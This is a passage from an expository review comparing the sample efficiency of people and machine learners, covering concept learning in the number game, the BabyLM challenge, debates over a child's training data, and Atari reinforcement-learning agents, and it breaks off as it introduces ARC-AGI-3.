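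Closeness to this Bayesian model is an imperfect measure of human-like learning. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, found a correlation of 0.66 between Tenenbaum's model and human answers. A neural network they trained first to imitate the model and then to predict human answers reached 0.81 on new example sets. Given 66 and 78, the Bayesian model favours "multiples of 6", whereas people lean towards "even numbers", so people follow the size principle less strictly than the model does. Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, report that theories written by AI agents also predicted people's answers better than the leading published models. But GPT's answers also differed more from people's than the Bayesian model's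 did, so the difference between GPT and people does not depend on treating the model as ideal.

### Different prior, weaker inference or the prompt?

Bazigaran and Sohn tested whether GPT had a different prior from people by fitting the Bayesian model to each set of answers. The best fit put 90% of the prior on mathematical rules for people and 100% for GPT, which suggests that GPT made less use of intervals. But this difference in priors explains little of the gap between GPT and people. Adjusting the prior and the amount of random error reduced the divergence to 0.30 for people and 0.49 for GPT, which narrowed the gap only from 0.20 to 0.19.

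A version that ignores the prior and picks the rule with the highest likelihood matched GPT better, at 0.42. Given only the example 10, this version picks the interval containing only 10, which has a likelihood of 1, and so rejects every other number. Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that GPT's inference is weaker because it relies on likelihood alone, and suggest that it may not consider several rules at once.

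Another possible explanation for some of the gap is the difference between one learner's best guess and a group's spread of opinion. After one example, most other numbers have less than an even chance of fitting, so a learner that weighed every rule correctly but had to answer yes or no would reject them, possibly every time it was asked. The human figures average the answers of different people, so if three out of twelve accept a number, it scores 25%. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared people and language models on 258 psychology experiments, found that repeated answers from one model vary much less than answers from different people.

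This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) measured GPT-4's probability of answering yes, which allows for graded judgments, and still found its judgments very different from people's. Ellis also points out that the game has no right answer, so a difference from people is not necessarily an error.

The results also depend on the prompt. Padmanabhan and colleagues gave the game to five language models, including GPT-4o, and found little sign of the size principle when the prompt contained only the question. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, answered yes for 85% of the numbers, compared with 24% for people. The researchers then listed each number's properties in the prompt, for example that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two. With this list, GPT-4o favored the smallest fitting rule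 about as often as people did. It could already identify these properties when asked about them directly, so the plain prompt had failed to make it use them. However, the longer prompt also supplied part of the prior by indicating which kinds of rule to consider.

Ellis used a language model to propose up to 100 rules in English for each set of examples. A program then weighed the rules using the size principle and a prior fitted to human answers. The combination matched people's answers closely, so the language model could propose suitable rules, although fitting the prior to people also improved the match.

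Given these results, a different balance between mathematical rules and intervals is the least likely main cause of GPT-o1-mini's answers. It remains unclear whether the model's inference was weak or the yes-or-no prompt concealed what it could infer. One could test this directly by asking the same model to list several possible rules after one example, then give a probability for each number.

### Newer models and related tasks

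GPT-o1-mini is now an old model, and there is little evidence on how its successors perform in this game. Wu and colleagues tested models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 on the number game, but did not report a separate score for it. In the one case they describe in detail, only 18% of eleven people accepted 41 after seeing 15, 39 and 35, while each of these three models accepted it in all ten of its runs, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd.

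The size principle does not by itself justify such certainty. The rule "odd numbers" covers 50 numbers, but the interval from 15 to 39 covers only 25, so the interval has eight times the likelihood after three examples. The models may have a strong prior for mathematical rules, or may have answered with the first rule that fitted. But Wu and colleagues chose this case because the models disagreed strongly with people, so it is weak evidence of how the models usually play. It is also no evidence of how they learn from one example, where GPT-o1-mini did worst.

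Newer models may not share this weakness. In one related task with Ogata and colleagues' invented animals, Gemini 4 Argon did well when given one positive picture and a hint about what to look for.

Guidance also helped o1, the larger relative of GPT-o1-mini. In *Learning a Doubly-Exponential Number of Concepts From Few Examples*, Sucholutsky, Zhao and colleagues used four pictures of aliens to teach eight invented words, each naming a property such as a dashed antenna. o1's accuracy was 76% when it worked through the words one at a time before labelling new aliens, and 50%, no better than guessing, when it didn't. People improved too, from 20% to 40%, but their score can't be compared with o1's because it counted an alien as correct only if all eight words were right.

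### Children and an image network

A comparison of children with an image network shows more directly how the prior affects the number of examples a learner needs. The network learned through training, so the comparison is not evidence about how well language models infer rules in context. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) showed six pairs of invented objects to 24 children aged five to seven and named the category in one, three or all six pairs. Shape, size or pattern defined the category. A convolutional network trained on the same kinds of pairs for 200 passes.

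With one labelled pair and easily compared pictures, children scored 100% on categories defined by shape, and the network scored 53%. On categories defined by size, the children scored 69% and the network 91%. Extra labels generally helped the network but did not reliably help the children. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the children's counted only the category members they found, while the network's also counted mistakes on other objects. The network's training data also included whether the two objects in each unlabelled pair belonged together, which the children were not told. Still, the reversal between shape and size fits the idea that a learner needs few examples when the concept matches its prior, and that the children and this network had different priors.

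## Learning language from a childhood's worth of words

By the age of 13, a child has heard or read roughly 100 million words. The figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 200 million, because children's surroundings vary and researchers extrapolate from much shorter recordings. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* (Houghton, Zhou and Pluth, 2026) puts the total for an average college student at about 350 million.

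Language models train on far more words than a child meets. Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and four tokens make about three English words. Pythia, a family of small research models, trained on about 300 billion tokens, or 225 billion words, which is 2,250 for every word the child has met. Qwen 3, a large model that Alibaba released in 2025, trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. That is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 for each of the child's. Depending on the estimate used for the child, this ratio ranges from 135,000 to 540,000. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

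These ratios don't measure sample efficiency, because the child and the model end up with different abilities. A large model also learns to program and to write in many languages, and even 2022 models predicted the next word better than people do. A fairer test is to train a network on as many words as a child encounters and see what it learns.

### The BabyLM competition

BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, does this. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. Entrants train a network on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in the Strict-Small track. At the average rate above, a child encounters 10 million words in about 16 months. The organisers supply text that includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants may choose their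 own.

The first two competitions set no limit on rereading. In 2024, networks that trained more tended to score higher, and the organisers decided that hundreds of passes over the same text were unlike a child's experience. Since 2025, a network may train on at most 1 billion words in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small, counting repeats. An entrant who uses the full allowance of text can therefore make ten passes, the same number the organisers used to train their own text-only comparison models. The rules do not limit computation, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, so a network can still do a lot of calculation on each word.

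Entrants may also use a larger model as a teacher, to write text or to mark the network's attempts. The text the teacher writes counts towards the limit, but the text it was trained on does not, so the network can get some of the benefit of a much larger dataset.

Most of the tests compare the probabilities that the network gives to different sentences. BLiMP, a grammar test, uses pairs such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table", and the network is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Other tests cover everyday knowledge, or keeping track of objects as someone moves them between boxes. For some other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the network gets extra training on each task.

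Two measures compare the network with people. One asks whether it learns words in the same order as children. The other predicts reading times from surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave a word. People tend to spend longer on words with high surprisal. Suppose that word length, frequency and similar factors explain a share $R_0^2$ of the variation in reading times, and that adding surprisal raises the share to $R_1^2$. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, give the score in the current version as

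$$q = \frac{R_1^2 - R_0^2}{1 - R_0^2}.$$

An increase from 20% to 24% gives 0.04/0.80, or 5%, so a low number on this measure can still be a real improvement.

### What networks learn from 10 or 100 million words

Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report these averages for the 2025 winners and for the strongest comparison model on the language tests:

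| Network | Words of text | Language tests | Similarity to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLM-Hard-Decay (winner, language tests) | 10 million | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| MoEP (winner, similarity to people) | 10 million | 53.2 | 31.5 |
| GPT-BERT (comparison) | 10 million | 57.3 | 9.5 |
| Simple Diffusion (winner, language tests) | 100 million | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| CLASS-IT (winner, similarity to people) | 100 million | 52.9 | 20.4 |
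| GPT-BERT (comparison) | 100 million | 63.0 | 18.5 |

GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. No new entry beat it on the language tests in the Strict track. AMLM-Hard-Decay did slightly better than GPT-BERT in the Strict-Small track by hiding the words it was worst at predicting. The most popular approach was to order the training text in a curriculum, but changing the training task or the network's design again worked better.

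Training on ten times as much text raised GPT-BERT's language score by less than 6 points. Part of that gain may come from using a larger network, since the organisers used one with about 120 million weights for the track with more text and one with 31 million for the track with less.

Scores varied widely between skills, which the averages don't show. On BLiMP, some networks trained on 100 million words came close to a Llama model with 70 billion weights. On the test of everyday knowledge, scores stayed within a few points of the 50% that guessing would give. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a prize-winning paper that tested whether networks notice when a speaker breaks the conventions of conversation. Networks trained on 100 million words fell well short of children on this test. A childhood's worth of text is apparently enough for a network to learn much of English grammar, but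 not what people know about the world or how they use language with each other.

The grammar result matters to linguists because of an old argument that children hear too little language to learn grammar without inborn knowledge of it. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, point out that a network can serve as a counterexample. If it learns a grammatical pattern without the inborn rule that supposedly makes this possible, the rule is not strictly necessary, though children may still have it. Such a counterexample is more convincing if the network has read 100 million words rather than 27 trillion.

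The 2026 competition added a test of physical common sense, so its averages are not comparable with those of 2025. On 8 September 2026, the highest public score in Strict-Small was 42.25, from a network that Yang and colleagues' AI research system, Qiushi Engine, developed largely by itself. The best score from another team was 41.80. The leaderboard is separate from the competition's awards. Qiushi Engine continued training an already trained network with more of the nearby words hidden, so the network had to use information from earlier in the text. At the same time, a second part of the training kept the network's predictions on ordinary text from changing.

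The two Qiushi Engine networks and the eight best from other teams, all trained on 10 million words, scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, which tests grammar. They scored between 36% and 41% on physical common sense, close to the 37.5% expected from guessing. More text helps with grammar. The best English BLiMP score that *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports is 80.75%, from the Strict track, which allows 100 million words.

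### Combining made-up words

BabyLM networks also can't pick up a new word from a few uses and combine it with others, as children do all the time. Charpentier and colleagues considered replacing the extra training in some tests with instructions in the input, but found that networks trained on so little text did not reliably develop in-context learning. They cite evidence that the mechanism behind it appears only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, 19 to 38 times the number of words in a childhood.

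Metalearning, which also helped networks to recognise handwritten characters, is another way to produce this ability. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, taught 25 adults a language of seven invented words whose meanings were rows of coloured circles. Four words stood for single colours. For one participant, "dax" might be red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. The other three were functions:

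- "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "Blicket" places the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "Kiki" reverses the order of the parts on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", one first works out the words before "kiki", which give green, red, green. "Kiki" then moves the blue of "lug" to the front, giving blue, green, red, green.

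Participants studied 14 examples, which stayed on the screen while they answered 10 new instructions. Their answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the correct answer was longer than any in the examples. Their mistakes followed patterns. In about a quarter of the mistakes, people gave one circle for each word, as if "fep" also named a colour.

The network was a small transformer, the standard design for language models, with about 1.4 million weights. It trained on 100,000 episodes, each with a new set of randomly generated rules, and went through them 50 times. Lake and Baroni then froze its weights and gave it the same task as the people. In the best of ten training runs, it was right 82.4% of the time, and 77.8% on the longer answers. When it always gave its most probable answer, it made no mistakes.

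The network's mistakes also resembled people's, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because during practice Lake and Baroni had replaced some correct answers with the kinds of mistakes people make, at about the same rate. The network's accuracy is more informative, because the network had to learn the meanings from the same 14 examples as the participants. But it had already gone through 5 million practice episodes, counting repeats, all in miniature languages of this type, while the participants had a lifetime of ordinary language and perhaps no practice with such puzzles.

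That practice also limited the network, which could handle new words in familiar kinds of task but not unfamiliar kinds of task. Lake and Baroni trained versions for two standard tests, SCAN, which turns instructions into actions, and COGS, which turns sentences into logical formulas. In one part of SCAN, a network sees the word "jump" only by itself and then has to follow instructions such as "jump around right twice". An ordinary network got 99.27% of these wrong, and the metalearning network got 0.22% wrong. But the metalearning network got every item wrong when SCAN required longer sequences than those in training, or when COGS required new kinds of sentence structure.

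*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that large language models can acquire a similar ability from large amounts of ordinary text, without specially designed episodes. Learning this ability may therefore require either well-designed practice or a vast amount of text. Neither resembles a child's experience, unless that experience includes much more than the words children hear.

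### What counts as a person's training data?

The LessWrong essay argues that children draw on more than words when they learn language. Evolution shaped the child's brain, and the child has spent years looking, listening and touching. A child who hears "zebra" while looking at one already has a good idea of animals and stripes, and only has to attach the word to the animal. A text-only network has to work out what a zebra is from other words. The brain also replays memories, so a child can learn from the same experience several times.

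Including sight makes the largest difference when comparing how much information a child and a language model receive. The essay estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits per second, after allowing for the overlap between them. Over 12 years, or about 200 million waking seconds, that is 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at 4 bits per token, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child has received about 15 times as much information as a model trained on that text.

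But people who are blind from birth are just as intelligent as everyone else, as Patel and the AI researcher Steven Byrnes point out. Byrnes, replying to the essay, estimates from memory that vision makes up more than 99% of what the senses send to the brain. If so, a blind child receives less than a sixth as much information as the text collection holds, and still learns to talk. By the essay's estimate, the other senses together provide about as much information as vision, so a blind child would still receive far more than the model. Either way, losing so many bits makes little difference to general intelligence, so bits are a poor measure of how much useful experience a child has had. Byrnes adds that a fair count would include the images many current models train on.

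Replay can explain only a small part of the gap. To turn 100 million words into 27 trillion, a child would have to replay every word 270,000 times. The essay itself reports that repeated text is nearly as good as new text for only about four passes. Byrnes also objects that people mostly stop attending to their surroundings while replaying a memory, so replay partly takes the place of new experience.

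The argument from evolution is harder to judge. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but each of its 3 billion base pairs carries only two bits, so 0.75 gigabytes is closer. He estimates that leading models have roughly 5 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, that is 5 terabytes, nearly 7,000 times the size of the genome, so evolution can't have stored a language model's worth of knowledge there.

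The human genome is too small to hold inherited knowledge on the scale of a model's weights, but it could hold a way of learning that greatly reduces the need for data. At about one bit per letter, the 100 million words a child meets contain around 500 million bits of information. The genome holds 6 billion bits. If a hundredth of it affected how children learn language, that would be 60 million bits, more than a tenth of what the words provide. A strong prior can also be compact. The 5,083 rules in Tenenbaum's number-game model can be described briefly, yet the model can settle on "powers of two" after four examples. Patel accepts that evolution probably found good settings and goals for learning, which would be a prior of this kind.

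A different explanation is that brains are simply larger. The essay gives the brain about 150 trillion connections, some 15 times the rumoured number of weights in one of the largest models, and larger networks need less data. Patel tests this with a formula from a 2022 study of Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's prediction error, $N$ is its number of weights, $D$ is its number of training tokens, and $E$, $A$ and $B$ are constants. When developers divide their computing optimally between model size and data, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large network would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total error. This would reduce the data it needs by a factor of $1.82^{1/0.28}$, or about 8.5, so the ratio of 270,000 would fall only to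 about 32,000.

This is a good argument that size isn't the whole explanation, but it assumes that the formula holds far beyond the networks researchers used to fit it. It also requires the smaller data set to give the same prediction error as the larger one. No child predicts web text that well, so part of the remaining 32,000 reflects things a child never learns.

Patel's strongest argument counts only the new experience that a new skill requires, which avoids the problem of how to count childhood and evolution. A trained model has already seen trillions of tokens, yet developers still pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single office skill. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error, it may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might try a textbook problem once or twice. That is at least 100 times as many attempts per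 problem, and the model also works on many more problems.

In driving, the comparison between people and machines depends heavily on which experience is counted. A teenager learns in about 20 hours, and Patel says that even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience are added, self-driving cars have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Patel reports 200 million miles for Waymo's cars and 10 billion for Tesla's. At 25 miles per hour, that is about 90 times the teenager's total for Waymo and 4,300 times for Tesla. Patel's range fits Tesla but not Waymo, unless one adds the billions of miles that Waymo has simulated. Patel attributes much of the difference to the small computers in cars, which limit the size of the network. Byrnes replies that no existing algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours even after 18 years of general experience.

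For language, how models compare with people depends on whether the models learn through training or in context. The essay's examples of fast learning, such as picking up a new notation from one example, are all in context. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes tests of language models and people on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", where "holds" has to agree with "man". The models did worse than chance, but unlike the people, they had received no instructions. When a later study put two example sentences in the input, a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion weights did at least as well as people.

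The model had already learned English grammar from its training text. The two examples only showed it what the task was, as the instructions had done for people. Patel's comparison is about skills that a model keeps after the examples are removed. Developers still teach those through training, which takes far more examples.

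## Learning Atari games in minutes or in hundreds of hours

In a video game, the learner's own actions determine which examples it sees. Nobody labels each move as right or wrong, and the score may not change until long after the move that mattered. People still learn to play a new game in minutes. In 2015, a neural network called the deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600 home console. It matched or beat a professional games tester on 29 of them, but only after more than 900 hours of play on each. Networks have since reached a similar average level with about two hours of play per game, although they do poorly on many of the games.

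### How a network learns from pixels and score

DQN learns by reinforcement learning, with the points it scores as rewards. It takes in frames of pixels and outputs a number for each possible joystick action. This number, $Q(s,a)$, predicts how many points the player will earn in future by taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and playing as well as possible afterwards, with later points counting slightly less. The network usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally tries a random one. Training then moves the prediction towards a target:

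$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the number of points just earned, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later points. Suppose a jump earns 10 points and the network then predicts 50 more for the best next action. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 10 + 0.99 × 50 = 59.5. If the network predicted only 40 for the jump, training raises that prediction a little. The network also stores its past steps and trains on them again, a technique called replay.

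Most of the target is the network's own prediction, which is meaningless at first. Only real points can correct it, and the correction spreads backwards gradually, from the move that earned the points to earlier moves. When rewards are sparse, the network has almost nothing to learn from until it scores by accident. If the first points require 20 correct moves in a row, each chosen from four options, random play succeeds about once in a trillion attempts.

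### Frostbite

In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. Landing on a white floe earns points, adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue. The player has to avoid the water, geese and bears, and enter the finished igloo before time runs out. Points come often, but completing a level takes a long sequence of planned moves.

In 2016, Lake and colleagues compared DQN with people on the Atari game Frostbite. DQN trained on 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play, but scored less than 10% as much as a human tester who had practised for about two hours. Improved versions reached 83% and 96% of the tester's score, but they also learned slowly. One reached less than 3.5% after two hours (random play would give 1.5%), 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231 hours.

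Two of the paper's authors also played, after watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. One scored 3,520 after about five minutes of practice and 7,810 after 15. The other scored 4,060 after about five minutes and 6,710 after at most 20. The tester averaged 4,335 over 30 sessions. The two authors' scores come from single games, and both were writing about Frostbite, so a typical beginner might not do as well. But a beginner could be many times slower than they were and still learn much faster than the network.

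Lake and colleagues suggest that people quickly work out what the objects are, how they interact and what the goal is. People can then switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or touching every ice floe exactly once, while DQN would need more training. Lake and colleagues accept that people start with years of relevant experience and the network with none. The same difference is the main point of dispute in comparisons of language learning. With games, however, researchers can make much of that experience useless and measure how much slower people become.

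### Redrawing a game to hide what people know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, did this with a game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, collects a key and goes to a door. They redrew the game in several ways but kept the same layout and shortest solution. For each version they recruited 120 new players online and did not tell them the goal.

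| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Filled space, and a different texture for every platform and ladder | 7.6 | 14.8 |
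| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Making things fall sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the time to about three minutes. With all the visual cues hidden, people took an average of 20 minutes, 11 times as long as in the original. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay, so this average probably understates the difficulty.

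The pictures helped people guess the goal. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did in the version with plain blocks.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important prior is that distinct objects are worth exploring, followed by the assumption that things that look alike behave alike. They rank both above knowing what particular objects are. The evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks in the table because, apart from the last version, the two slowest versions each hid two things. The version with decoys also lacked pictures. Removing the pictures added 2.5 minutes, and the decoys added another 3.4. In the other version, filling the empty space added 2.9 minutes, and giving each platform and ladder its own texture added 2.9 more. All four priors clearly matter, but the differences between them are small.

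The researchers also checked whether the redrawn games might have been harder for people simply because they were harder to see. They trained a network on similar versions of a smaller game, with an extra reward for exploring because a standard method had not come close to finishing even this game after 10 million steps. The network needed about 4 million actions to finish, and hiding the objects or their meanings made no significant difference. It needed nearly twice as many when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, probably because a convolutional network is built to treat things that look alike in the same way. Visual clutter is therefore unlikely to explain most of the human results, though some clutter may confuse people but not a network.

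People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 when new textures hid what the objects were and what players could do with them. The network needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people who had these cues, and about 600 times as many as people who didn't. The hidden cues explain only a small part of the gap. Players without the cues still knew about gravity, arrow keys and video games in general, and they may also have learned in a better way.

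Priors can also hurt performance. In another game, with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### An agent that learns objects, rules and goals

If people learn games quickly because they look for objects, rules and goals, a program that does the same should also learn quickly. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built such a program, called EMPA. It describes a game by how each type of object moves, what happens when two types touch, and what wins or loses the game. For example, touching a red block might be fatal, and the player might win when no blue blocks are left. With ten types of object, there are more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible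 descriptions.

EMPA uses Bayesian inference to find the descriptions that best explain what it has seen, as the models of the number game do. It starts by treating all descriptions as equally likely, so its prior knowledge lies in what the descriptions can express. To learn more, it plans moves that will make two types of object touch for the first time. Once it has a good description, it simulates possible moves and chooses a plan that leads towards winning.

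The researchers tested EMPA on 90 simple games with several levels each, and 20 people played each game. Plain coloured blocks stood for all objects, so nobody could guess the rules from pictures. Their measure of learning efficiency combines how much of a game a player finishes with how quickly. For a player who completes $L$ of a game's $N$ levels in $S$ steps, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{L}{N} \times \frac{L}{S}.$$

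A player who completes all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, about 1,600 times the 0.0000032 scored by a player who completes two levels in 250,000 steps.

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. An improved version of DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, more than 1,000 times on 45 and more than 10,000 times on 22. In the game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key that opens the exit. EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. The improved DQN took 250,000 steps to finish two levels and had not finished the others after a million. It also touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them, whereas people and EMPA learned after only a few touches.

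EMPA had two large advantages over the network. It received a list of the objects and their positions instead of pixels, and it described games using a subset of the language in which the researchers had written them. The comparison shows how much the right assumptions can help, as with the program model of handwritten characters, but it does not show where a learner could get them. Tsividis and colleagues say that the networks were never meant to learn like people. But the built-in language was not enough on its own. When the researchers replaced EMPA's planned exploration with random exploration, it failed at many games that required a long sequence of steps before any reward.

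A later program, described in *AXIOM* (2025), removes the first advantage. It learns simple games from raw pixels within 10,000 steps without a neural network, though its designers built in assumptions about objects and how they interact.

### Human-level average scores after two hours

Other researchers kept the general-purpose networks and tried to get more out of each hour of play. Their standard test, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) puts this at 1.85 hours of play per game, close to the tester's two hours of practice, and gives the usual way of scoring:

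$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

A score of 0 equals random play, and 1 equals the human player.

EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) presented in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, was the first agent to exceed 1 on both the mean and the median. It learns to predict what will happen after each action, and uses these predictions to search through possible moves before choosing one. The score is a single number that often doesn't change, so it provides too little information to learn these predictions. EfficientZero therefore also learns by comparing its prediction of the next situation, a list of at least a few hundred numbers, with what the network computes from the next frame. Without this comparison, its mean fell from 1.94 to 0.88 and its median from 1.09 to 0.34.

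Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) reached a similar level in *Bigger, Better, Faster* with BBF, which does not search ahead. BBF has a much larger network than DQN and makes eight training updates per action, while DQN made one for every four actions. Replaying experience this often can make a network fit its early experience too closely, so BBF regularly resets some of its weights partly or completely. Like EfficientZero, it learns by predicting future situations.

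Progress since then has been modest. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) raised the mean and median scores. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) slightly higher than BBF's.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Games above human | Frostbite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
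| EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 | 1.020 | 14 of 26 | 0.05 |
| BBF | 2.247 | 0.917 | 1.045 | 12 of 26 | 0.54 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2.428 | 1.286 | not reported | 15 of 26 | 0.25 |
| Controlled bootstrapping (2026) | 1.799 | 1.045 | 1.070 | 14 of 26 | not reported |

Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, combined five BBF networks in a less compute-intensive setting with two updates per action. This raised the interquartile mean score from 0.84 to 0.96 but took about eight times as much computation. Making a single network about five times as large lowered the score to 0.72, so size alone does not make these agents learn from less play.

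These networks start without knowledge of objects, keys or ladders, so an agent doesn't need human priors to match the tester's average score after two hours. But the test compares scores at the end, and people's advantage is greatest in the first few minutes.

### Where the networks still fall short

The averages hide large differences between games. In Breakout, EfficientZero scored 414 and the tester 30.5, for a normalised score of 14.3. Breakout alone contributes 0.55 to EfficientZero's mean of 1.94. The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of scores, so it avoids this problem but also omits the worst failures. In Private Eye, BBF scored 40 and the tester 69,571. EfficientZero V2 scored 0 in Freeway, where the player has to get a chicken across a busy road.

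Another measure, the optimality gap, averages how far each score falls below 1, with no credit for scores above 1. BBF's gap was 0.344, so by this measure it was still about a third short of human level. *JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proposes the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores. The paper's agent had about the same mean as an earlier agent, DIAMOND, but did well on different games, which the ordinary mean doesn't show.

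The choice of games also helps the networks. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that these 26 do not require advanced exploration or memory. Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF on 29 other Atari games and found them significantly harder. Most of BBF's design choices helped even more on those games, so they were not simply tuned to the original 26. Across all 55 games, BBF with two hours of play roughly matched DQN with 256 hours.

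The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) beat the human score in every game in a larger set of 57, but it needed 390 million frames per game, or about 1,800 hours. Private Eye, Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge, which are all hard to explore, were among the last it mastered. Learning to predict the next frame helps a network use what it has seen, but doesn't by itself lead it to rewards it has never reached.

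### Playing an altered game

Lake and colleagues predicted that changing the colours or appearance of objects would ruin DQN's play. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this and other changes, most of which made the games easier. In Pong, for example, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, and networks had learned to judge where the ball was from the paddle's position. When the opponent stood still after returning the ball, its position no longer showed where the ball was, and the networks played worse. Other changes stopped the cars in Freeway and the ice floes in Frostbite.

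About 130 people practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. They did better on the altered version in 13 of the games. The networks had trained on 200 million frames of the original games. Even IMPALA, the network most robust to the changes, lost more than half its performance on the altered versions of 10 of the 15 games.

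The comparison favours people in two ways. The researchers chose games on which they expected people to cope and most networks to fail, though every network also did worse on average across a broader set of about 30 changes. People could learn while playing the altered version, whereas the networks' weights stayed fixed and the networks had not been trained to learn a new game in context, as a language model can. The results show that the networks' skill depended on details of the original games, but exaggerate how much better people are than networks at transferring what they know.

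Programs that first identify the objects on the screen were barely affected by colour changes. One type lost less than 30% of its performance on 9 of the 15 games, but all of them did much worse after most changes to the rules. Representing objects evidently helps with transfer, but a program can still learn rules that hold only in the original game.

Blüml and colleagues did not test EfficientZero or BBF. The closest evidence for agents that learn in two hours comes from the 2026 work on controlled bootstrapping, which also included tests on Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. After 25 million steps on 200 levels of each game, the agent averaged 0.40 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on new levels, compared with 0.33 for a standard method. Without the scores on the training levels, we can't tell how much of the shortfall came from poor transfer and how much from failure to master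 the games.

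## Working out unfamiliar puzzle games: ARC-AGI-3

The Atari agents learned each game by changing their weights over at least two hours of play. A large language model can also try to learn a game in context, from a record of its own moves and their results, without changing its weights. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how well models do this. The games come without instructions, and a player scores well only by using few actions compared with people. Every leading model scored below 1% in March, but the best had reached 100% by November.

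### Games without instructions

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Players have to find out for themselves what the controls do and what counts as winning.

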